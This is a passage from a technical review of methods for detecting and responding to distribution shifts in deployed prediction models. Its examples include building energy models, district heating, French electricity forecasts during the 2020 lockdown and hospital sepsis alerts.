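The analyst may need only some of the outcomes to recognise a change. Given the usual scatter in the office building's readings, four meter readings on 28°C days would put the average gap after the retrofit more than three standard errors from zero. At 20°C, where the gap is much smaller, it would take about 86 readings.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true outcomes with many guesses. Its method, PPRM, extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful changes. A second model, or the deployed model itself, guesses the outcome of every unchecked case. These guesses are *synthetic labels*. At each step, PPRM estimates the deployed model's loss as

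η × (average guessed loss on unchecked cases) + average over checked cases of (true loss − η × guessed loss)

where η sets how much weight the guesses get. Take η = 1, and suppose the guesses imply that the model is wrong on 8% of unchecked cases. On the checked cases they imply 9%, but the true figure is 15%. The guesses are too optimistic by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 14%.

If the checked and unchecked cases come from the same source, the guessed losses cancel on average, however bad the guesses are. Good guesses make the estimate steadier, because they remove some of the luck in which cases the expert happened to check. The best η is

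η = covariance of true and guessed loss ÷ [(1 + n/N) × variance of guessed loss]

with n checked and N unchecked cases. If the guesses are unrelated to the true losses, η is zero and PPRM ignores them. In use, PPRM estimates η from earlier steps only, which keeps the current data from influencing its own weight.

PPRM then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to these estimates, with a tolerance above the normal loss. The rule's guarantee on false alarms still holds for any kind of shift, however inaccurate the guesses are, which is impossible for monitors that use no outcomes.

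The experiments used one checked and 15 unchecked cases per step, and mostly allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. In the first experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs. In the second, they gave a language model harder questions from step 200 onward. The table shows when each monitor raised an alarm.

| | Photographs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| True average loss passes the limit | 600 | 280 |
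| PPRM | about 760 | about 500 |
| Checked cases only | about 800 | about 530 |

A monitor that used no outcomes never raised an alarm about the photographs during the test. PPRM raised an alarm 30 to 40 steps sooner than a monitor using only the checked cases, so it needed 30 to 40 fewer expert checks. The quality of the guesses mattered more for the questions, where the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five guessing models and at step 450 with the strongest.

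The inputs changed in both experiments, and the guessing models could detect some of the new mistakes. A change only in the relationship between inputs and outcomes is harder to detect. If an energy company used a similar method with guesses based on the old chiller, the guesses would match the model's predictions both before and after the retrofit. The guessed loss would therefore always be zero, and only the meter readings would show the change. The guarantee would still hold, but PPRM would be no faster than a monitor that used only the checked cases, and it might be slightly slower because its limits have to allow for a wider range of possible values.

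### Choosing which outcomes to buy

PPRM's correction needs checked cases that represent the current data. Other methods choose more deliberately, to get more information from each outcome.

Yu and colleagues' method first runs a test that uses no outcomes, and requests outcomes only if that test raises an alarm. One version of the first test tracks the classifier's uncertainty, and the other compares each input with earlier values. A second test uses the requested outcomes to confirm or reject the alarm. On benchmark data, the method did better than DDM while using far fewer outcomes. But the second test can only remove alarms, so the method misses every change that the first test misses. With a first test at the 5% level, it would request no meter readings after 95% of changes like the chiller retrofit. The benchmark results suggest that the changes in those data affected the inputs or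 the classifier's uncertainty.

CDSeer, from Pham and colleagues, buys outcomes whether or not anything looks unusual:

1. Group the most recent cases into clusters with similar inputs.
2. Pick a sample from the clusters, amounting to at most about 1% of the cases, and ask experts for the outcomes.
3. Store these outcomes, discard the oldest ones, and extend the stored outcomes to similar cases nearby.
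4. Train an "inspector" model on the result.
5. Compare the inspector's predictions with the deployed model's on each new case, and pass the disagreements to a detector such as DDM or Page–Hinkley.

The two-worlds argument does not apply to this use of disagreement, because the inspector is trained on new outcomes. After the relationship changes, the inspector's predictions reflect the new relationship while the deployed model's still reflect the old one, so the two begin to disagree.

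Sampling from clusters also protects against missing rare conditions. If hot days make up 5% of an office's record and the engineer buys readings for 20 days at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them is hot, which would leave the engineer with no evidence about the chiller. If the hot days form their own cluster, the sample is certain to include at least one.

On a dataset from Ericsson, CDSeer's precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was 57.1% better than that of the leading earlier method, and it used 99% fewer outcomes. Getting these results on one company's data doesn't establish that they are typical. CDSeer lacks PPRM's guarantee on false alarms. It assumes that cases with similar inputs have similar outcomes, and does not correct for the mistakes this causes. It could miss a change that affects only a few cases within a large cluster. An operator with a budget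 for regular checks could use part of it on randomly chosen cases, to get an estimate with a guarantee, and the rest on cases from unusual conditions.

### How often do real changes leave a trace?

The direct tests by Lukats and colleagues and by Solozobov cannot show how much a monitor without outcomes would miss, because the experimenters decided in advance whether the changes would affect the inputs. All the known changes in the insect data did, while Solozobov's reversed outcomes never did. Wang and colleagues found that changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes are the most common kind of shift, but this doesn't show how much the monitor would miss either, because the inputs may have shifted at the same time.

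An experiment that could answer the question would need models whose outcomes arrive late but do arrive, such as those for several hundred buildings with delayed meter data:

1. Freeze the models, store their inputs and predictions for two or three years, and set the monitors in advance to raise a false alarm in 5% of stable quarters.
2. When the outcomes arrive, look for relationship changes in the prediction errors, and confirm them with work orders, leases and meter records. The people doing this should not know when the monitors raised alarms.
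3. Count how many confirmed changes were followed by an alarm within three months.
4. Count the alarms in quarters without a change, matched by season and type of building.

The matching is necessary because the weather shifts every season whether or not the building changes. If alarms followed 30% of the changes and 5% of the matched quarters, the monitors could detect about a quarter of the changes. With 100 confirmed changes, the 30% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

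The second step is the hardest. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that the dates of real changes are rarely known, and that whether the data appear to have changed depends on which periods the analyst compares. Buildings are a good place to start because invoices help date equipment changes, such as the installation of a new chiller. But invoices would over-represent planned changes, and searching the model's errors for signs of change would over-represent large ones, so the experiment should report the two groups separately. The results would also be specific to buildings. In fraud detection, for example, criminals have a reason to keep the inputs looking normal while they change what they do.

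## Which detected changes mean the model should be withdrawn

Once outcomes arrive, an operator can tell that a model's errors have changed but may still not know why. The table shows the office model's prediction error, in kWh, after four different events. In every case, the meter reads 100 kWh below the prediction on a day with a recorded temperature of 33°C.

| What happened | 15°C | 20°C | 28°C | 33°C |
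|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner installed the new chiller | 0 | −13 | −67 | −100 |
| A tenant who used 100 kWh a day moved out | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| A replacement thermometer reads 5°C too high | 0 | −40 | −100 | −100 |
| The electricity meter reads an eighth too low | −63 | −68 | −88 | −100 |

Someone buying electricity should refit the model after either of the first two events. The other two don't change the building, so refitting after them would fit the model to the instrument's faulty readings.

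Researchers disagree about how far statistics can distinguish such cases. After a few weeks of varied weather, an analyst could tell the four events in the table apart by how the error depends on temperature, which partly supports those who think statistics can do a lot. But if the owner had kept the old chiller and stopped cooling a third of the building, the slope would have fallen from 20 to 13.3 kWh per degree, and the errors would have matched the new chiller's at every temperature. No test on these readings could separate the two changes, and anyone paying a contractor for the chiller's savings needs to know which one happened.

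Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* that change-point detection needs more statistical testing, because most algorithms flag a date for lowering a score without checking whether the difference is significant. Their method, CHASM, takes the dates flagged by any such algorithm and tests whether the average, the spread or the links between variables differ significantly before and after. It discards the dates that fail and reports which variables changed at the others. In one experiment, adding this step reduced the percentage error by a factor of 23.

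The paper's own industrial case, a gas compressor, shows the limit of testing for significance. According to the paper, the compressor's readings change much more often because the machine has entered a different operating state than because damage has begun. A change of operating state is a real change, so with enough data it will pass any significance test. Testing therefore removes flags produced by chance but keeps those produced by harmless changes in operating state.

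Energy engineers mostly take the other side and want a person to decide. *IPMVP's Snapshot on Advanced Measurement & Verification* (Webster, 2020), a white paper with contributors from Berkeley Lab, concludes that "no automated silver bullet exists" and that somebody has to apply project details and professional judgment. Calling the site can save a lot of time puzzling over a flag. Touzani and colleagues, whose search raised nearly as many false flags as true ones, also leave the final decision to a person.

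### Five responses

The person who investigates an alarm has five main options.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | Nothing lasting has changed, or the model is supposed to show the change | A run of quiet Fridays; a retrofit, if the model measures its savings |
| Exclude the period | A temporary event is over and is unlikely to recur | A two-week closure for repairs |
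| Repair the data | The process is the same but the record of it is wrong | The replacement thermometer |
| Refit | The process has changed for good and there are enough new data | New tenants, two months after they moved in |
| Withdraw | The errors are too large for the model's purpose and a refit is not yet possible | A model with no summer data, on the first hot day |

The same event can belong in different rows for different users, as the chiller retrofit does for an electricity buyer and an engineer measuring savings. A yearly holiday calls for a new input rather than an exclusion.

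SBW Consulting's *Potential Analytics for Non-Routine Adjustments* (2018) describes a change that meter readings alone don't explain. From 6 am to 10 pm on the weekdays between 12 and 23 May, a building used 17% less electricity than its model predicted. If this drop happens every May, the model lacks an input. If not, it was a non-routine event, and the savings estimate needs an adjustment.

For savings estimates, SBW Consulting recommends that the engineer first establish that an event occurred and that its effect is large enough to matter, using a threshold set beforehand in the project's plan. The engineer then determines, in order, whether the event was temporary or permanent, whether its load was constant or variable, and whether it increased or reduced consumption. An engineer with a good reason may delete a temporary event from the data, but should delete no more than 25% of the readings,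 or 91 days in a year of daily data. This limit comes from an ASHRAE guideline.

A temporary event between the baseline period and the period after the retrofit needs no correction, because neither period includes it. A permanent change in that gap is the hardest case, because its effect and the retrofit's begin together in the data. If a tenant leaves while the contractor is installing the chiller, for example, the engineer usually has to calculate the tenant's share of the change from equipment lists and working hours.

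Whether to withdraw a model depends on how its errors compare with those of whatever would replace it. Suppose the electricity buyer's fallback is to assume that tomorrow's use will equal today's. In steady weather, with the usual daily scatter of 40 kWh, that guess is wrong by about 45 kWh on average. After the chiller retrofit, the old model's average error is 68 kWh at 28°C and 34 kWh at 20°C. The buyer should therefore drop the model in July but could keep it in May, although the building has changed just as much in both months. The withdrawal can be short, because seven steady days at 28°C give an average accurate to about 15 kWh, which is enough to start correcting the slope.

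The model trained without summer data must be withdrawn on the first hot day, although nothing in the building has changed. A lasting change is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for withdrawal.

### Most alarms can be false even with a good detector

Suppose an energy company checks 1,000 meters every day, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check. In a 30-day month, it runs 30,000 checks and gets about 30 false alarms. If 20 meters really change during the month and the detector catches 18 of them, the company gets about 48 alarms, of which 18, or about 38%, are real. If half of 1,000 buildings changed once every two years, there would be roughly 20 changes a month.

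The share depends on how often buildings change as much as on the detector:

| Situation | False alarms | Real changes caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 18 | 38% |
| Only 2 meters change, with 90% caught | 30 | 1.8 | 6% |
| False alarms are five times as common | 150 | 18 | 11% |
| A stricter threshold: 0.02% false alarms, 15 changes caught | 6 | 15 | 71% |

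In the first situation, a company that withdrew every model after an alarm would withdraw 30 sound models to catch 18 failed ones. This makes sense only if leaving a failed model in place costs more than about 1.7 times (30 ÷ 18) as much as needlessly replacing a sound one.

A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. If a phone call cleared up nine in ten false alarms and never dismissed a real one, 3 false alarms would be left alongside the 18 real ones, so 86% of the remaining alarms would be real. The second check has to bring in new information, because a similar test on the same readings would repeat most of the first test's mistakes.

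### Errors that resemble their neighbours

The third row of the table is realistic because successive errors in daily energy data tend to be similar, or *autocorrelated*. Bourazas found that autocorrelation can make CUSUM raise false alarms about five times as often as its design allows.

Gondian and Thiery describe a simple way to see the effect. If ρ is the correlation between one day's error and the next, then n days carry about as much information as

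n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

independent days. With ρ = 0.48, the value in one of their examples, a year of 365 days is worth about 128. A month is worth about ten and a half, so the average error over a month varies about 1.7 times as much as an analyst would expect from independent days. A test of that average with a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm then has a chance of about 24%. For 1,000 stable buildings, that is 240 false alarms a month instead of 50.

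A rule applied to each day separately keeps its average rate of false alarms, but the false alarms come in clusters. An operator may treat three alarms in one week at the same building as three separate pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

To test uncertainty estimates on buildings known not to have changed, Gondian and Thiery simulated 3,000 French homes without retrofits over six years, using real weather and randomly generated occupants. They fitted each model to one year and predicted the total for each of the other five, which gave 90,000 tests of every method. A total outside the predicted range would therefore look like a saving or a loss where there was none.

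Methods that ignored autocorrelation generally gave ranges that were too narrow, and they got worse as ρ moved away from zero. Two methods that accounted for it gave 95% ranges that contained the true total close to 95% of the time. ASHRAE's approximate formula, which is common in the industry, did well on average, but its accuracy also varied with ρ. These results are good evidence that analysts can fix much of the problem for daily data. However, the test was easier than real use, because the published results leave out vacation days and real occupants are less regular than simulated ones.

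The correction can also make long-range predictions worse. In a worked example with one simulated house, Gondian and Thiery used software to estimate ρ together with the rest of the model. The estimate was 0.84, and the error of long-range predictions rose from 7.9% to 11.7% of average use. The error one day ahead was only 6.4%, because the fitted model relied more on yesterday's reading and less on the weather. That makes it the wrong fit for measuring a year's savings, which depends on long-range predictions. Gondian and Thiery recommend fitting the model first as if ρ were zero, estimating ρ once from its errors, and refitting with that value.

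### Seasons that look like events

Seasons cause the same trouble over a longer period. Suppose the office model predicts 30 kWh too much every summer because it has no input for sunshine or holidays. That error is three-quarters of the daily scatter. CUSUM with its common settings would raise an alarm after about 17 days, every June, even though nothing at the building had changed. If the company used the same model everywhere, it would get alarms from hundreds of buildings in the same few weeks.

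Perry and Muller (2022), in *Automated Shift Detection in Sensor-Based PV Power and Irradiance Time Series*, tested removing the seasonal pattern before searching for shifts. Two solar experts at NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, marked the sudden shifts in 101 records of daily solar output and sunlight. For each calendar date, Perry and Muller took the median value across the years and subtracted it from every year's value for that date. They then tried several search methods and settings, and counted a marked shift as found if a method placed a change within 30 days of it.

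PELT did best on the records corrected for seasonality, finding 73% of the marked shifts on average, with an F1 score of 0.767. The best method on uncorrected records scored 0.745, so the correction helped only a little. Both F1 scores are somewhat inflated because Perry and Muller chose the settings using the same 101 records.

The subtraction can also create false shifts. Suppose a sensor's readings jump by 10 units in July of the second of three years. From January to June, two of the three years are at the old level, so the median is too. From July to December, two of the three are at the new level, so the median is at the new level. Subtracting the median removes the real jump in the second July and creates four false ones, in the July and January before it and the January and July after it. The problem is worst when the jump falls near the middle of the record.

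Most of the shifts in these 101 records came from replaced hardware or altered software, such as a new scale factor that nobody wrote down, rather than from a change in how well the panels worked. Perry and Muller's software cuts the record at each detected shift and keeps the longest undisturbed piece. This is safe for estimating how fast panels age, but it discards data that could have been corrected if the scale factor were known. The cut could also remove evidence of a real panel failure, which the analyst cannot distinguish from a hardware or software change using the search alone.

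### How common are non-routine events?

The base-rate arithmetic depends on how often buildings change, and good estimates of that are scarce. Webster calls unexpected changes in energy use the most significant complication for meter-based savings estimates. But Granderson, in *Advanced M&V Field Results and Research*, an undated Berkeley Lab presentation, says the field had plenty of experience with such events but no comprehensive data on their frequency or size. It was also unclear how far they cancel out when a utility adds up many buildings.

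Granderson's figures from a Connecticut pilot show how much metered savings can differ from engineers' forecasts. One group of projects came within 20% of the forecast and together achieved 84% of the expected savings. A second group fell more than 35% short and achieved 55%. In a third, results ranged from 253% above the forecast to 184% below it, and total savings were 5% of the forecast. A saving more than 100% below the forecast means that the building used more energy after the project than the baseline model predicted. Non-routine events are an obvious possible cause, but a poor forecast or a badly installed measure would produce the same meter readings.

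*Detecting the undetected* (2020), also from Berkeley Lab, covers research on the frequency, nature and direction of non-routine events, and treats deciding how large an event must be to deserve action as a separate problem from detecting it. The laboratory has since combined statistical and engineering methods in *A hybrid statistical-engineering approach to enhance the performance of non-routine event detection* (2026). For a company with its own portfolio, the most relevant rate is the share of its own alarms that are real, which it will know within a year or so if it records what each investigation found.

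### Ranking alarms by physics

A utility that can inspect only a few dozen sites a month needs a sensible ranking of its alarms more than a verdict on each one. Bugajski, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) tested such a ranking in Aalborg, Denmark, in *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating*. In district heating, a central plant sends hot water to each home, where an installation extracts heat and returns the water cooler. A faulty installation extracts too little heat, so the difference between the supply and return temperatures falls and the home has to draw more water for the same heat.

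Their detector estimates the probability that a change occurred on each date, but a large change and a trivial one can both have a probability near 1. They therefore score each change by

probability × ln(1 + Z) × ln(1 + J) × ln(1 + C)

where Z is the distance from the previous month's average in standard deviations, J is the size of the jump, and C compares the net change over the surrounding days with the jump itself. Take two certain changes with C equal to 1. A 15-degree fall that is six standard deviations from normal scores 3.7, and a 1-degree fall at four standard deviations scores 0.8. The score then gets a sign. A smaller temperature difference or a larger flow counts as bad, and the reverse counts as good. Homes where both went the wrong way come first in the list.

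The flow and the temperature difference have to be judged separately, because both can change while their product stays the same. A home needs four times as much water to get the same heat from a 10-degree difference as from a 40-degree one. Watching only the product, as utilities do, would miss that change.

Bugajski and colleagues used the score to rank 1,522 six-month records, 648 of which ended with a customer reporting a fault. Of the 25 highest-ranked records, 24 ended with a reported fault. They summarise the whole ranking by its average precision, which is the share of reported faults among the records down to each fault's position, averaged over all the faults. A random order would get about 0.426. Ranking by signed probabilities alone got 0.542, and the full score got 0.772. With PELT in place of their own detector, the same score got between 0.733 and 0.807, depending on the penalty.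 In this test, the method of scoring the detected changes mattered much more than the algorithm that detected them.

The base rate explains part of the 24 out of 25, since 43% of the records had a reported fault. The records without faults also all came from one winter. Among records that ended in March or April, only 9.4% had a reported fault, and the score's top 25 contained 16 of them. On this fairer comparison, the score did slightly worse overall than the utilities' usual method, which ranks homes by how small the temperature difference is. Adding the two rankings together worked best. An inspector following the combined ranking would have found half of the 91 faults in 59 visits, compared with 77 for the usual method and about 480 in random order.

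These results are the best evidence here that using knowledge of the equipment improves on statistics alone. But they come from one network, and Bugajski and colleagues developed the score on the same data. Some of the "false" alarms may also have been faults that no customer had noticed.

### Separating a changed relationship from unfamiliar inputs

Some newer methods try to narrow down the cause automatically. *WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild input shifts, raises an alarm about harmful changes, and sorts those into relationship changes and input shifts too extreme to adapt to. Like PITMonitor, it ranks each new case among earlier ones and tests whether the ranks have become uneven, but it first reweights the earlier cases to match current inputs.

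Suppose 10 of 100 reference days were hot, and the model's errors were larger on all of them than on any other day. In a heatwave, 30% of days are hot. A typical hot-day error is larger than 95 of the 100 reference errors, so a run of such days would soon set off an unweighted test. A weighted test matches the reference data to the heatwave by counting each hot day three times and each other day 0.78 times. The same error is then only in the top 15%, which is not unusual when 30% of days are hot, so the test raises no alarm.

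If the weighted ranks still become uneven, the main explanations are that the relationship has changed or that the new inputs are too unlike the reference days for any weighting to correct the difference. A second test, on the inputs alone, helps to distinguish the two. A retrofit in an ordinary July would trigger the first test but not the second, which points to a changed relationship. If the model had only winter data, the first hot days would trigger both.

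This distinction helps the operator choose a response. An extreme input shift means the model has no basis for its predictions, so the operator should withdraw it until there are data from the new conditions. A relationship change means somebody has to find out what happened. But each of WATCH's two categories can cover several causes. The new chiller, the departed tenant and the faulty electricity meter all appear in the readings as relationship changes, but the first two call for a refit and the third for a repair. Both kinds of change can also happen at once. If the owner replaces the chiller during a record heatwave, both tests may raise an alarm, and the heat could hide the effect of the retrofit. The method also needs observed outcomes.

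### Separating a changed population from broken data

WATCH does not address whether the world has changed or only the record of it, as with the faulty thermometer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest and colleagues, deals with this case without using current outcomes. Its main example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A sharp drop in recorded listening time can look the same in the inputs whether subscribers are listening less or a step that matches listening records to accounts has failed and filled the gaps with zeros. In the first case, more subscribers will leave, but in the second they are as loyal as before.

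Existing methods for estimating accuracy without outcomes assume which kind of change occurred. Leest and colleagues tried two of them on this example. Reweighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries over the old outcomes, which in effect assumes that only the recording changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

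| What really changed | Assume no change in F1 | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, each method did worse than making no adjustment at all. When both things changed, so did both methods.

The proposed remedy is to collect evidence about the recording itself, and then to rerun the past under present conditions:

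1. Log how the system produced each input, such as whether the matching step succeeded, how old the data were and which version of the software ran.
2. Compare these logs with those from a reference period whose outcomes are known, to find what has broken.
3. Damage the reference data in the same way. If matching now fails for half of all accounts, blank out the listening time for half of the old ones.
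4. Reweight the old cases to resemble today's population, using only the inputs that the fault did not touch.
5. Run the model on the result and score it against the known outcomes. This estimates how well it is doing now.
6. Repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference estimates what that repair would gain.

In tests on the subscriber data with missing values, Leest and colleagues' estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 13.5 percentage points when they assumed no change. The error was 12.3 points when they reproduced only the fault, 4.5 when they reproduced only the population change, and 3.0 when they reproduced both. Reproducing both usually gave the best estimate on other data too, but on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score.

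The sixth step is the most useful for deciding how to respond to an alarm. In a twelve-week example with five deliberate faults, matching to subscribers' profiles failed for a substantial share of accounts in week 6, but repairing it would have gained very little. A change in how the system recorded payment types mattered more. By week 12 the listening data were badly out of date, but updating them would have lowered the F1 score. It can therefore be better to keep the model running as it is, even after correctly diagnosing a large fault.

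Reweighting assumes that subscribers still behave as similar ones did before, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a relationship change. In week 8 of the example, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the drop. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons that Leest and colleagues did not establish.

The experiments also used simulated faults, mostly on the assumption that someone had already identified them correctly. How well this works with real incidents depends on the logs. For a building, the log would record which thermometer and which meter supplied each reading, so an engineer could compare the date of the alarm with the date of the sensor replacement before changing the model.

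## Whether an alarm comes early enough to help

A correct alarm can still come too late. The people using the model may hear about a large change before the detector has enough data to flag it, and a small change can take months to detect. How much an alarm helps therefore depends on the delay, how long the change lasts, and what the operator would have done without the alarm.

### The shortest possible delay

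The formula for the shortest achievable average delay, ln(1/α) ÷ D, comes from a lower limit that Gary Lorden proved in 1971. It can also be written as ln(γ) ÷ D, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements by language models, explains that each observation after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and that keeping false alarms rare means collecting ln(γ) units before raising an alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that Lorden's worst case covers both the timing of the change and the data before it.

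For normally distributed daily errors, a shift of δ standard deviations gives D = δ² ÷ 2. The table applies the formula to the office building, where one standard deviation is 40 kWh. The last column, taken from JMP's statistics software guide *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, shows how long CUSUM takes to raise an alarm with its common settings.

| Lasting shift | Formula, one false alarm per 1,000 days | Formula, one per 465 days | CUSUM, one per 465 days |
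|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kWh (2 standard deviations) | 3.5 days | 3.1 days | 4.0 days |
| 40 kWh (1) | 14 days | 12 days | 10.4 days |
| 10 kWh (0.25) | 221 days | 197 days | 139 days |

CUSUM detects the two smaller shifts faster than the supposed limit because the formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. At one false alarm per 1,000 days, it overstates the delay for small shifts, because random variation also takes a long time to resemble a weak signal and a lower threshold is enough to keep false alarms that rare. By Bourazas's approximation, a CUSUM tuned to a 10 kWh fall would take about 83 days to detect it. So 221 days is a rough guide and not a strict minimum, but 83 days is still about 25 times the delay for an 80 kWh shift.

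A small shift can add more total error to a savings estimate before the alarm than a large one. Over 83 days, a 10 kWh shift adds 830 kWh, while an 80 kWh shift adds less than 300 kWh before a good detector finds it. But someone buying electricity day by day would hardly notice the smaller shift, because it raises the average absolute error by only about 3%.

The formula assumes the analyst knows exactly how the errors behave in normal conditions. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) extends the limit to cases in which the analyst knows only a range of possibilities. D then measures the distance from the closest distribution that still counts as normal. If an average error of up to 10 kWh in either direction is normal, a 40 kWh shift is only 30 kWh outside the range, and the formula gives 25 days instead of 14.

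These delays are long compared with an ordinary refitting schedule. An operator who refits every 30 days waits 15 days on average between a change and the next refit. By the formula, a detector is faster than that schedule only if the shift is larger than about one standard deviation. For smaller shifts, the alarm would still have some value, because the operator would learn from it that the older data may no longer apply, which a routine refit does not show.

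### French electricity demand in the first lockdown

The lockdowns of 2020 were too large a change to miss, and Obst and colleagues measured how they affected forecasts of French electricity demand. Their main model was a generalized additive model (GAM), a type that EDF, the main French electricity supplier, relies on. It adds up separate curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs, and also uses the previous day's demand. The researchers trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019 and tested several ways of adapting it. The table gives the average percentage error.

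| Forecast | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, never updated | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, not told about the break | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, told the date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| GAM fine-tuned on new data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| GAM adjusted with Italian data only | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| GAM treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
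| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The GAM's root mean squared error rose from 1,085 to 2,961 megawatts in the first month. If steady overprediction caused the whole increase, the shift was about 2.5 times the ordinary scatter, and a good detector would have needed two or three days of errors to find it. Obst and colleagues set the date of the break by hand instead of using a detector. They chose 16 March, the day before the lockdown officially began, because people's behaviour had already changed. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so forecasters had some warning.

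Comparing the two Kalman filter rows gives an idea of how much a prompt alarm can help. A Kalman filter updates a model's coefficients after every observation, and gives new data more weight when the current coefficients are more uncertain. In this study it rescaled the GAM's existing curves instead of learning new ones. One version used the date of the change, greatly increasing the coefficients' uncertainty on that day so that they adjusted quickly to data from the next few days. This lowered the error from 3.66% to 2.73% in the first month and from 1.89% to 1.62% in the following weeks.

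A detector with a delay of two or three days might have captured much of that gain, but anyone who followed the news could have captured all of it. The figures are therefore more relevant to an unannounced change of similar size, such as the failed data feed at the Mayo Clinic. A model can also partly recover without a detector or the date of the change, since the uninformed filter was much more accurate than the GAM that was never updated.

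By late spring the combined forecast was nearly as accurate as before the pandemic, but the comparison is not quite fair. The earlier period includes the winter, and error fell from 4.83% to 3.12% even for the GAM that nobody updated, probably because demand was returning to normal. Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which makes all the errors somewhat smaller than they would be in real use.

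### Sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals

Hospitals faced the same shock with a different kind of model. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. The university's hospital set the alert threshold at 6.

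*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts in four hospital systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the counts by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Days since first case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
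| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had prompted the pause by reporting far too many alerts.

A simple monitor could have flagged the rise sooner. In the eight weeks before the first case, the weekly share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The share passed a limit three standard deviations above that average, 10.3%, in the second week of the pandemic, one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. The same rule applied to the number of alerts would not have triggered an alarm until the fourth week, because the number of patients was falling while the share with an alert rose. A single hospital's figures would be noisier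 than these totals, so the time gained would probably have been smaller.

It is less clear what the hospital would have learned from an earlier alarm. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) presents the case as a failure of the model. It says that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the hospital switched the model off because its alerts were spurious. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, although Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital's oversight committee, is an author of both papers. They write that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, leaving a sicker group of patients, which could explain the higher share, but they did not measure the model's accuracy.

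The pause may have been sensible either way. Nurses have limited time, and Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals' procedures for responding to an alert assume bacterial sepsis, so they might not suit a COVID-19 patient even if the alert is accurate. But the pause is better evidence that staff can recognise an unmanageable number of alerts than that they can recognise an inaccurate model.

Epic has since changed the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had fixed coefficients, and the second, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays, reports that the second version still produces a heavy load of alerts, most of them false, and that its performance varies widely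 between hospitals.

### Alarms that were late, or that nobody needed

Two Canadian studies ran detectors on hospital data from the same months. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto. Its detector, which doesn't need outcomes, detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. Meanwhile, the average accuracy of the model that read the X-rays barely changed.

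The delay depends on how quickly images arrive. In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues raised the proportion of male patients. The detector never found the change with 500 images, and with 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%. A large provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, which the researchers accept could be too slow for doctors to act on. They still recommend input monitoring as a prompt to test the model again, partly because average performance can stay stable while performance on one disease declines.

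Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts whether patients at seven Toronto hospitals will die within two weeks. Comparing the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data revealed no shift. A 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the pandemic's first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, both of which hospital staff would have known about without a detector.

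The alarm could still be useful as a trigger for updating the model. Subasri and colleagues report that updating after alarms raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with a model that never changed. The AUROC is a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, so the unchanged model can have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the study's own scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. They also chose the update settings by trying many on the data, so the size of the benefit is doubtful even if updating helped.

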